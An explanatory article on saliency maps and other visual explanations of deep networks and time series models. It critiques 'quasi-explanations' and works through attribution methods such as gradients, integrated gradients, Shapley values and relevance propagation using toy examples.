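# Visual explanations of deep learning and time series models, and why many are quasi-explanations

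## Networks, time series and the pictures made to explain them

Visual explanations of machine learning models are pictures that show something about how a model reaches its output. Researchers make them mostly for deep neural networks, which do too many small calculations for anyone to follow by reading the arithmetic. The best-known kind is a heatmap over a photograph, with warm colours on the pixels that counted most towards a label such as "boat". Researchers have since used the same kind of picture for models of time series, which are sequences of measurements over time, such as the voltage of a heartbeat, the vibration of an engine or the price of a share.

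Two of these displays appear in an early paper by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, objected that many such pictures are only "quasi-explanations", because they rest on machine-learning terms that mean nothing in the field where people use the model. A reader needs to know a little about how a network works to judge either the pictures or the objection, and a very small network is enough to show it.

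### From an input to a class score

A deep network is a collection of simple computing units arranged in layers. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes how each unit takes in values from the previous layer, typically forms a weighted sum of them and then applies a nonlinear function. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The value a hidden unit takes for a given input is its activation.

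Suppose a toy network has to decide whether a three-sample signal contains a spike. The samples are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4. Hidden unit A multiplies them by −1, 2 and −1 and adds the results, giving −0.2 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.4. Hidden unit B multiplies each sample by 1, giving a sum of 1.6. A common nonlinear step then leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero, so the activations are 1.4 and 1.6. Unit A is active when the middle sample is well above its neighbours, and unit B is active when the signal is high overall.

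The output layer then combines the two activations into one class score for each class. The score for "spike" is 3 × 1.4 − 1.6 = 2.6, and the score for "no spike" is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, which gives about 92% for "spike" and 8% for "no spike". The network of Simonyan and colleagues does the same with 4,096 hidden units in the last layer before the output and 1,000 class scores.

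Explanation methods often use the class score rather than the probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes, a score of 0 for "spike" and −2.4 for the other class gives "spike" a probability of 92%, even though a score of 0 is no evidence of a spike. The probability is high because the other score is low. Simonyan and colleagues, who generated images to represent a class, pointed out that an image can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of all the others. They also tried optimising the probability and found the resulting images less clear.

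The gradient is a list with one number per input element. Each number is the rate at which an output changes when that element rises slightly and the others stay fixed. In the toy network, the middle sample affects the "spike" score through unit A (3 × 2 = 6) and unit B (−1), so its entry in the gradient is 5. Each outer sample has an entry of −3 − 1 = −4, so the full gradient is (−4, 5, −4). Raising the middle sample from 1.0 to 1.1 lifts the score from 2.6 to 3.1, an increase of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

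If the middle sample is lowered to 0.2, unit A's sum becomes −0.2, the nonlinear step turns it into zero, and only unit B still affects the score. The gradient is now (−1, −1, −1), although no weight has changed, so a slight rise in the middle sample *lowers* the network's score for "spike". Simonyan and colleagues start from the case of a linear model, where the gradient is simply the weights and is the same for every input. In a deep network, the gradient describes how the score changes near one input and may be quite different elsewhere.

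Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. It compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Gradient-based explanations instead keep the trained weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input.

### Three families of network

Real networks differ in how they connect their units. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the main designs for time series. A convolutional network slides a short set of weights along the whole input. Sliding unit A's weights (−1, 2, −1) along an hour of signal, for example, would give an activation at every position, with high values at narrow peaks. A recurrent network processes the series in order and carries a hidden state forward, so the state at each step depends on the new measurement and the previous state. The long short-term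 memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with "gates" that control how much of the old state is kept. A transformer updates each position with a weighted average over all positions at once, and it computes those weights, called attention, from the data. The averaging ignores order, so designers have to add information about time separately.

### How a time series is stored

A series with a single variable is just an ordered list of numbers. With several variables it becomes a table, with a row for each variable (often called a channel) and a column for each time step. Here are four hours of invented readings from a hospital patient:

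| Variable | 08:00 | 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 82 | 85 | 97 | 110 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 97 | 97 | 95 | 91 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.0 | 37.1 | 37.6 | 38.2 |

A heatmap for this input has twelve cells, one for each reading, but an ordinary electrocardiogram (ECG) with twelve channels, recorded for ten seconds at 500 samples a second, fills 60,000. The channels are also related, because they all record the same heart from different places on the body. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) give the example of right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that leaves characteristic patterns in channels V1 and V6. A heatmap that treated each channel separately could miss the relation between these patterns.

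A model can use the table for several tasks, such as classification, forecasting, or grouping similar series without labels. A classification model assigns one label to the whole table, such as "stable" or "deteriorating", after training on many series with known labels. A forecasting model predicts future values, such as the heart rate at noon. It has no class scores, so an explanation has to be about a predicted number. Somebody has to choose which number, because the readings that matter for the heart rate at noon may differ from those that matter for the temperature at three o'clock.

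### What a reader sees

The first display is the heatmap over the input, usually called a saliency map. Each pixel, or each variable at each time step, receives a score, called its attribution, for its importance to one output. The colour shows the size of the score. On a time series, the colours usually run along the curve or in a band beside it. Montavon and colleagues show a heatmap for a photograph that a network classified as "boat". Kovalerchuk and colleagues reproduce it and observe that a person can recognise the boat from a highlighted group of pixels that represent its mast. The word "mast" comes from the person, since the heatmap contains only pixels and colours.

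A second kind of picture shows what makes a particular unit active. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) presents the input patterns that excite individual feature maps. A feature map is the set of activations that one sliding set of weights produces. Simonyan and colleagues instead made a synthetic image by starting from a blank input and using the gradient to change the pixels step by step until the score for a chosen class was high. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe LSTMVis, a tool for text. The user picks a phrase such as "a little prince", and the tool displays the hidden units whose activations exceed a threshold, along with other phrases that activate the same units.

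Another kind of picture is a map of points, in which each dot is a whole case, such as a patient or an image, and the reader takes dots that lie close together to be alike. Principal component analysis (PCA) and t-SNE are two common methods for reducing many measurements per case to the two coordinates of such a map. Kovalerchuk and colleagues reproduce maps of breast lesions with 81 ultrasound measurements each, coloured by diagnosis. The PCA and t-SNE maps look very different, although they show the same lesions.

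### Explanation after the fact

Most of these pictures are post hoc explanations, produced by a separate procedure after training without changing the model. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, which classifies a case using a few tests like "is this value above 5?" *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) similarly distinguishes post hoc explanation from transparency, which means understanding the mechanism by which a model works, but adds that the distinction is not absolute.

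Post hoc explanations come from a procedure separate from the network, which can introduce its own errors. One such method feeds many inputs to a network, records the outputs and fits a decision tree to the pairs. Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out that if a new case resembles none of those inputs, the tree may give a tidy reason for it that has little to do with the network. Peter and colleagues found that methods of the same name could also produce substantially different explanations in different software packages.

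Still, people have good reasons to like the pictures. A post hoc method works on a model that already exists, so nobody has to give up accuracy for readability. It can also require little computation or extra labelling. Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass through the network per map, and no human annotation beyond the image labels already used in training. Heatmaps can also help people check whether a network owes its high accuracy to some quirk of the data, a concern that Montavon and colleagues stress.

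Kovalerchuk and colleagues add that people take in an image all at once but work through text and formulas in sequence. Their example is an ancient proof of Pythagoras' theorem that consists of a drawing and the single word "see". They explain why pictures ought to work, but don't compare people who had a picture with people who did not. The drawing also has an advantage over a heatmap because it contains everything needed for the proof.

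### Why a series is harder to judge by eye

Most of the methods come from work on photographs. Peter and colleagues counted 51 explanation methods in six software packages that support time series, and only 16 of them were explicitly developed for time series. Heatmaps are harder to check on time series than on photographs. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, and can therefore notice when a heatmap for "cat" highlights the sofa. People can't read the waveform of a spoken digit in the same way. Adult male and female voices, for instance, differ in their fundamental frequency, typically 90 to 155 hertz for men and 165 to 255 for women. Frequency is how quickly a pattern repeats, so no single sample has one, and colouring individual samples cannot show it.

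Medical signals have the same problem. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) includes heatmaps for a model that infers heart rate from an optical pulse sensor. Every time point in that signal mixes the heartbeat with interference, so a highlighted point could reflect either, and the paper describes these maps as of limited use.

Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, suggest that time series are harder to understand than images or text because people are not used to seeing the world as a plotted signal, but they do not test this. There is a little evidence from users. Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, cite an evaluation of a tool that let people freely inspect a time series classifier, in which non-experts could not make use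 of that freedom. This result may not hold for people who read ECGs for a living.

It seems too strong to count time series in general as "non-intelligible data", as *Interactive dense pixel visualizations for time series and model attribution explanations* (2024) does. Peter and colleagues treat the ECG as an exception, because cardiologists can find well-defined patterns in the raw trace. How intelligible a time series is depends a good deal on who is looking and on whether their field has already named the shapes in the signal.

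### Two questions about every display

The names matter because a convincing picture makes it easy to confuse whether a display is true of the model, which researchers call its faithfulness, with whether it is in terms that experts in the field use.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example for the second question. A cardiologist reads a heartbeat as a sequence of named parts: the P-wave, the sharp QRS complex and the T-wave. A heatmap that marks sample 137 as important may well be highlighting the right place, but the cardiologist still has to work out which part that sample belongs to and what about it mattered.

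A display can be true of the network without giving its reader a reason, and the reverse can also happen. The gradient (−4, 5, −4) is exactly true of the toy network at that input, but no cardiologist would call it a reason. Any cardiologist could understand the sentence "the model found an enlarged heart because the QRS voltage was high", and many would agree with it. But the sentence would be false if the network had instead picked up the background noise of the recorder in one hospital's cardiac ward, which only testing the network could reveal.

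## What makes an explanation a quasi-explanation

Kovalerchuk and colleagues define their terms by what an expert in the field of application, such as a radiologist for a model that reads chest X-rays, can do with a model. A model is *explained* if the expert accepts it based on both evidence that it is accurate enough and knowledge or theory from the field that goes beyond the dataset. It is *explainable* if the expert understands it and knows how to apply it to new cases, but does not yet accept it as causal or as consistent with that knowledge. They also give a second definition, based on vocabulary alone, in which a model is explainable if it uses only domain terms, which are words and quantities that already have a meaning in the field. A model is *quasi-explainable* if its explanation contains terms foreign to the field. Their examples are distances, weights and hidden layers.

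Kovalerchuk and colleagues give the example of a rule that puts a case in class 1 if x₁ is above 5, x₂ is below 7 and x₃ is above 10. If the three variables are familiar measurements, an expert can follow the rule and apply it to the next patient but may still not know why it works, so the rule is explainable but not explained. The researchers compare this to Kepler's work on the planets, which fitted the observations before anyone had a theory of them. If x₃ is instead the activation of a hidden unit, the rule is just as short and accurate, but it is now quasi-explainable.

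An explanation can meet one definition of "explainable" without meeting the other. A decision tree branch with 50 conditions on blood tests uses only domain terms, but Kovalerchuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it easily. It is also unclear how strictly they mean their definition. Read literally, it makes any explanation with even one term from outside the domain a quasi-explanation. They probably don't want that, because they ask how many such terms an explanation can include and still be useful, and they leave the question open.

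### The boat and its mast

Kovalerchuk and colleagues' main example is a heatmap of a boat that highlights pixels on the mast. To get from those pixels to "it is a boat because it has a mast", a person has to recognise the shape, know what a mast is and know that boats have them. They call this explaining one black box with another, because the user who did not know why the label was "boat" now does not know why these are the right pixels. A developer could describe how the software traced gradients back through the network, but that would only explain how the pixels got their scores.

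When a heatmap highlights a boat's mast, the pixels don't show whether the network responded to the mast itself, a long vertical edge, or a thin strip against the sky. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2026) connects black boxes to a puzzle from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Pointing at the rabbit cannot show whether the word means the whole animal or some part of it. Similarly, a network that responds to any thin vertical line could produce the same heatmap for this photograph, and might also call a lamp post a boat, so the reader is only guessing that the network recognized a mast.

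The guess is easy to make for a boat. Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out that in medical imaging, a radiologist may be unable to match the highlighted pixels to anything like a tumour, or may decide that they are not a tumour.

### A coefficient that changes with the unit

Kovalerchuk and colleagues have a similar complaint about linear models, which many people regard as the easiest kind to interpret. A linear model multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds up the results, and people often explain it by saying that the variable with the largest coefficient matters most. Their counterexample uses an object's length and weight. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a courier's model classes a parcel as "large" when this score is above zero:

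0.3 × length in decimetres + 0.5 × mass in kilograms − 10

A parcel of 20 decimetres and 12 kilograms scores 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 − 10 = 2, so it is large. Mass seems to matter more than length because its coefficient is larger. If the courier records length in metres, the coefficient for length has to be 3 to give the same answers, and the parcel still scores 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 − 10 = 2. Length now seems six times as important as mass, although no parcel has changed class.

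The obvious objection is that a competent analyst would standardise the variables first. This means subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. Each coefficient then gives the change in the score when a variable rises by one standard deviation, and the unit drops out. If the lengths at one depot have a standard deviation of 4 decimetres, the standardised coefficient is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and in metres it is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 as well. But the result now depends on which parcels are in the sample. If a second depot handles parcels of more uniform length, the same model gives a different ranking:

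| Coefficients per | Length | Mass | Looks more important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimetre and kilogram | 0.3 | 0.5 | Mass |
| Metre and kilogram | 3 | 0.5 | Length |
| Standard deviation, first depot (4 dm, 2 kg) | 1.2 | 1.0 | Length |
| Standard deviation, second depot (2 dm, 2 kg) | 0.6 | 1.0 | Mass |

Standardised coefficients usefully show which variable typically moves the score more among these parcels, but they don't describe the model on its own. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023) repeat the argument about units in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, using an invented cancer rule in which the coefficient for tumour size is 0.3 per square millimetre and therefore 30 per square centimetre. They add that statistical remedies tend to introduce assumptions that are hard to justify for the data at hand.

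Kovalerchuk and colleagues would instead translate the linear model into many small rules in real units. For parcels between 20 and 22 decimetres, for example, a rule could be "large if the mass is above 8 kilograms". Anyone at the depot can understand this rule, but it only approximates the model. A parcel of 21.5 decimetres and 7.5 kilograms scores 0.2, so the model classes it as large, but the rule does not. Rules for narrower ranges would reduce the error, but more of them would be needed.

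Ranking the variables still requires judging what counts as a big difference. In their example, a rule covers a range of 10 metres and 50 kilograms. If the smallest differences that matter to an expert are 2 metres and 5 kilograms, the range contains 5 units of length and 10 of weight. If the smallest weight difference that matters is instead 25 kilograms, the range contains 5 units of length and 2 of weight, and the ranking is reversed. Experts can at least debate these thresholds in metres and kilograms, but the problem returns when no expert is available. Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, needed such thresholds for part of a classifier. They lacked the medical knowledge to set them, so they used a quarter of each variable's standard deviation.

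This matters for time series with several variables. Kovalerchuk and colleagues exempt a series with a single variable, such as temperature at different moments, because every entry has the same unit, but a table with heart rate, oxygen saturation and temperature mixes units. The gradient for a temperature reading is the change in the output per degree, so if the hospital switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit and adjusted the network to match, that gradient would shrink to five-ninths of its size and the heatmap would change colour.

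They go further and argue that a sum of blood pressure and temperature has no meaning in medicine, so an explanation that adds such different variables is at best a quasi-explanation. This seems too strong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that physicians have developed hundreds of scoring systems, which add up points for unlike things. Her own example predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests and subtracts one if the person is 40 or older, and a total of 4 means a risk of 95.3%. These conditions are yes-or-no, so there are no units to convert, although somebody had to choose the cut-offs. Such a total can also become a domain term once doctors use it every day.

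### Who has to supply the meaning?

According to the argument against heatmaps, an explanation is for someone who reasons in the terms of a field. A heatmap contains only locations and scores, so that person has to supply the meaning, and the heatmap does not explain the output to them.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that explanations are social, in that one person passes on knowledge to another, taking account of what the other already believes. If this is right, the same heatmap can be a quasi-explanation for one reader and a good explanation for another. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, criticise heatmaps as explanations for ordinary users but accept that they help developers notice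 when a classifier relies on an irrelevant part of an image. Kovalerchuk and colleagues also grant that a gradient-based account may be a deep explanation for a computer scientist.

Domain terms can therefore be foreign too. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers wrote explanations of a medical model. They often used jargon such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix", the fault Kovalerchuk and colleagues have in mind. But 22% of the explanations of individual results meant for patients relied on unexplained medical terms such as "microaneurysms", which a doctor would understand but many patients would not.

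There is good evidence that experts reason in the terms of their field. Pazzani and colleagues interviewed an expert who identified a Bell's vireo by its thick legs, faint "spectacles" and weak wing bars, and compared it with species that people might confuse it with. In several years of reading radiology and ophthalmology journals and bird guides, they had not found a heatmap used to explain an image, except in material about deep learning.

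The definition causes a problem when a network uses only features that the field has no name for. Suppose a network predicts heart failure from a slight asymmetry in the ECG that no cardiologist has described. A true explanation would need a new term, and under the definition it would be a quasi-explanation until cardiologists adopted that term. A developer who had to use existing terms would probably name the closest familiar pattern, and the explanation would be false.

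The claim that a heatmap contains only locations and scores is mostly right. Rudin shows two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. They show where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. On an ECG, though, the locations have meaning of their own. AIhub's *Applying explainable AI algorithms to healthcare* (2022) includes a heatmap for a recording that a model classed as low-quality, with red on the part of the image that mattered most to the prediction and purple on the part that mattered least. A cardiologist can read the time and voltage at any point on the trace, so only the colour is in foreign terms. Being half in domain terms is an advantage over a display of hidden units, but a definition based on whether an explanation contains a single foreign term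 does not capture that advantage.

A heatmap is not necessarily flawed because viewers have to interpret it themselves. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* treats every explanation as a combination of evidence from the model and a person's interpretation of it. On that view, a heatmap is the evidence. Pazzani and colleagues ran an experiment with 336 students, none of them expert bird watchers, to test whether the missing words do any harm. The students learned to tell apart pairs of similar species. After each guess, one group saw the correct bird with labelled arrows on its distinguishing features, another saw heatmaps over the same features, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers drew the heatmaps by hand to make them as accurate as possible. Students with heatmaps needed about as many attempts as those with no explanation, while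 students with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer.

This is fairly strong support for Kovalerchuk and colleagues, because both kinds of feedback marked the same places and only the arrows came with words. But the students were beginners, and an experienced bird watcher would probably recognize a highlighted wing bar.

### When the true reason is a bad one

Rudin describes an X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and referred to the type of equipment. "The score was high because the image has the word 'portable' on it" would be a true explanation that a radiologist would understand but never accept as a medical reason. By the definitions of Kovalerchuk and colleagues, the model is therefore explainable but can never be explained, even though its flaw is known.

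This shows that calling a model "explained" requires an expert to approve of the model as well as understand it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues include approval because they want models that hospitals can safely use, and Huber and colleagues state that the goal of interpretability is to convince the end user that a model is good enough. But an explanation that convinces the user *not* to use a model is at least as valuable. In this case even a heatmap would have helped, because anyone can read a highlighted word.

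A milder conflict arises when the network is right but incomplete. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same bird photographs, starting from different random weights. Bird watchers recognise the species in question by two markings, but each network relied on only one of them. Pazzani and colleagues would report both markings to users, who mostly want to know how to recognise the bird. This is sensible advice about birds, but it would be a false account of either network.

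### True of the model, and in domain terms

Because vocabulary and truth can vary independently, there are four possible cases:

| | In domain terms | In foreign terms |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the model** | A short list of rules that is itself the model | The gradient (−4, 5, −4) of the toy spike detector |
| **False of the model** | A fluent written rationale for a score that came from something else | A random heatmap presented as an explanation |

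Rudin describes a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The explanation is true because it is the whole model, and a judge could read it in a few seconds. The rules could still be unfair or unwise. The random heatmap comes from Kovalerchuk and colleagues, who show one over a handwritten 3 as an example of a picture with no relevant information.

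Fluent rationales are the most worrying case. Suppose a hospital attaches a text generator to the X-ray network, and the generator writes "a small pleural effusion on the right suggests heart failure" when the score came from the word "portable". The sentence uses domain terms, and a radiologist would probably find it much more convincing than the true explanation.

Defining "explainable" by vocabulary does not exclude this sentence. Kovalerchuk and colleagues do require elsewhere that explanations in healthcare be sound, meaning that they adhere to how the model works. They also count an unfaithful decision tree fitted to a network's outputs as a quasi-explanation, although such a tree can be entirely in domain terms. Here they use the word for a false explanation, but their definition covers only explanations in terms foreign to the domain. It is clearer to keep "quasi-explanation" for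 foreign terms and to call the other fault a lack of faithfulness.

### Neighbouring objections

Kovalerchuk and colleagues quote Miller to support their distinction between "explainable" and "explained". Miller separates how well a person could understand a decision from the act of explaining it, but does not require an expert to accept the decision. Miller also says that people usually want to know why one thing happened *instead of* another, so a good answer depends on the alternative they have in mind, and the right vocabulary cannot guarantee such an answer. In Miller's example, a system labels an animal as a spider instead of a beetle because it has eight legs and beetles have six. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, the system answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labeled "spider". "Training set" is a machine-learning term, but it would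 probably not trouble an entomologist.

Kovalerchuk's own group seems to be the main user of the term "quasi-explanation", and apparently no one has replied to it directly. Others have made much the same point without the term. For instance, *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI* (2021) argues that experts need explanations in the language and concepts of their own field. A new term was perhaps unlikely to catch on in a field where, according to *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022), there is no agreement on what "explanation" means.

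Rudin objects to explaining black boxes mainly because, she argues, a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model completely, nobody would need the model. This argument applies best to explanations that are themselves models, such as a decision tree fitted to a network. It doesn't apply to the gradient of the toy network, which is exactly true at one input but doesn't replace the network. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it and concluded that it depended on race. Rudin thinks that COMPAS may not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would be false of the calculation, even though it is in plain words and might fit most of the predictions.

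Rudin recommends building models that people can read directly, as do Kovalerchuk and colleagues, but their reasons lead to different judgments of the rule for the courier's parcels. A depot manager could understand the 8-kilogram rule immediately, which is what Kovalerchuk and colleagues want. Rudin would presumably object that the rule gets the 7.5-kilogram parcel wrong, and that the original formula, with two variables and a constant, was simple enough to show the manager.

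## Saliency maps: sensitivity and contribution

A saliency map scores each pixel's importance, which can mean either sensitivity or contribution. *Sensitivity* is how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. *Contribution* is how much of the output is due to the pixel, compared with a baseline input such as a black image. Both produce one number per pixel, so the heatmaps look alike.

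The toy spike detector shows how sensitivity and contribution differ. For the signal (0.2, 1.0, 0.4), the gradient of the "spike" score is (−4, 5, −4), so the score is equally sensitive to the two outer samples. This network has no constant terms and gives a signal of zeros a score of 0. Multiplying each sample by its entry in the gradient therefore gives its contribution relative to that signal. The contributions are (−0.8, 5.0, −1.6), which add up to the full score of 2.6. The third sample counts against a spike twice as much as the first because it is twice as large.

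### Sensitivity: the gradient and SmoothGrad

The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by its entry in the gradient:

sensitivity to pixel i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the class score and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. A single backward pass gives the entries for all pixels.

Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, measured sensitivity by direct experiment instead. They slightly raised one colour value of one pixel, ran the network again and recorded how much the overall size of the activations changed in each block of layers. This takes a separate run for every colour value of every pixel, or 3,072 runs for one of their 32 by 32 pixel images.

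Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled, because the gradient can differ a lot between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the image, computing the gradient, repeating this many times with fresh noise and averaging the results:

SmoothGrad for pixel i = average of ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ over random noise ε

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output for an image is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that image. The cleaner map therefore accurately describes a slightly different model from the original. Someone also has to choose how much noise to add, and more noise gives a smoother map that describes a wider neighbourhood of images but is less informative about the original image.

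### One function, several correct answers

An element can matter a great deal even though the output is not sensitive to it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, demonstrate this with a small network that computes the following function:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

x₁ and x₂ could represent two signs of a disease, either of which is enough for the maximum score of 1. For a patient with both signs, the input is (1, 1), the sum is 2, and the output is 1.

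If x₁ rises to 1.1 or falls to 0.9, the sum is still above 1 and the output stays at 1. The same is true of x₂, so the gradient is (0, 0). SmoothGrad gives values above zero only if the noise sometimes pushes the sum below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for each input, this happens about 8% of the time, so each input scores about 0.08. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it practically never happens.

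Occlusion measures contribution by removing one element at a time. It replaces the element with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop in the output:

occlusion score of i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by its baseline value)

On a photograph, the software usually slides a grey or black patch across the image and runs the network once for each position. In the example, with a baseline of (0, 0), removing x₁ leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, a drop of 0. Removing x₂ also gives a drop of 0, although removing both would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

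Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with cases like this. The method starts at the baseline, which the formula calls x′, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It computes the gradient at points along the way, averages these gradients and multiplies the average for each element by the total change in that element:

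IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the points on the line are (α, α), and the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient is (1, 1) on the first half of the line, where the output is still rising, and (0, 0) on the second half. Each sign has an average gradient of 0.5 and changed by 1, so its attribution is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradient is 1 at only the first two, so each sign gets 0.4. With 25 steps, each gets 0.48. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the right total.

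Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, the method puts the elements in some order, starts from the baseline and switches the elements to their actual values one by one. Each element gets credit for the change in the output when it is switched on, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

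φᵢ = average over orders of [f(elements before i, and i, switched on) − f(elements before i switched on)]

Whichever of x₁ and x₂ comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each input again gets a credit of 0.5.

Now suppose the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), a patient with both signs at half strength. The sum is already 1, so the output stays at 1 all the way from the baseline to the actual input. The gradient is zero along this whole line, so integrated gradients gives attributions of 0 to both signs.

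| Method | Question about each sign | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Would a slight change in it alter the output? | 0, 0 | 0, 0 (uses no baseline) |
| Occlusion | Would the output fall if it alone went to the baseline? | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | What is its share of the change along a straight line from the baseline? | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | What does it add on average, over all orders? | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

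All of these numbers are correct. Slightly changing either sign does not change the output, and neither does removing one sign while the other remains. The output is 1 higher than for a patient with neither sign, and this difference is attributed equally to the two signs because they play the same part. The output is no higher than for a patient with both signs at half strength, so under that comparison there is no difference to attribute. It would be a mistake to read a zero gradient as meaning that the sign played no part in the diagnosis.

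### What it takes for contributions to add up

Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Shapley values have it too. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), completeness lets people read each attribution as a part of the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Because of completeness, they could report that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages would be meaningless for a map of sensitivities. Completeness also lets people check the calculation. If the attributions don't add up to the difference in output, the software used too few steps.

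Occlusion scores do not always add up to the change in output from the baseline. In the example they sum to 0, although the output rose by 1. The sum can also be too large if the output depends on both signs being present. The function min(x₁, x₂) is 1 at the input (1, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Removing either sign lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is 2.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided, so two complete methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the same function. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller input and alone limits the output, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output rises only when the second input is added, and each input comes second in half of the orderings. The researchers admit that preferring one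 result is "somewhat subjective".

Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because even twenty elements have over a million subsets and a small photograph has thousands of pixels. Programs therefore sample subsets or treat whole regions of an image as single elements. One approximation, KernelSHAP, runs the model on sampled subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Another, GradientSHAP, averages integrated gradients over many baselines taken from the data.

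Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute over whether to switch an element off by replacing it with a baseline value, regardless of the other elements, or with the values it tends to have given the others. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data. With a baseline of 0 and an input of (1, 1), the first approach gives x₁ all the credit, but it requires running the model on (1, 0), an input that never occurs. With the second approach, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, so each gets half the credit (if the average output is 0). This describes the data reasonably well, but it credits an element that the model never uses. The same problem arises in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

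### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the previous layer, in proportion to what each unit added to the sum. It then divides each of those amounts in the same way until it reaches the input. The basic rule for the relevance R of unit i is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here, j runs over the units that unit i feeds into, k runs over all the units that feed into j, and w stands for the weights. In the spike detector, the score of 2.6 is 4.2 from unit A minus 1.6 from unit B. Unit A's sum of 1.4 came from −0.2, 2.0 and −0.4, so its 4.2 splits in the same proportions into −0.6, 6.0 and −1.2. Unit B's −1.6 splits into −0.2, −1.0 and −0.4. Adding the two gives (−0.8, 5.0, −1.6), the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input.

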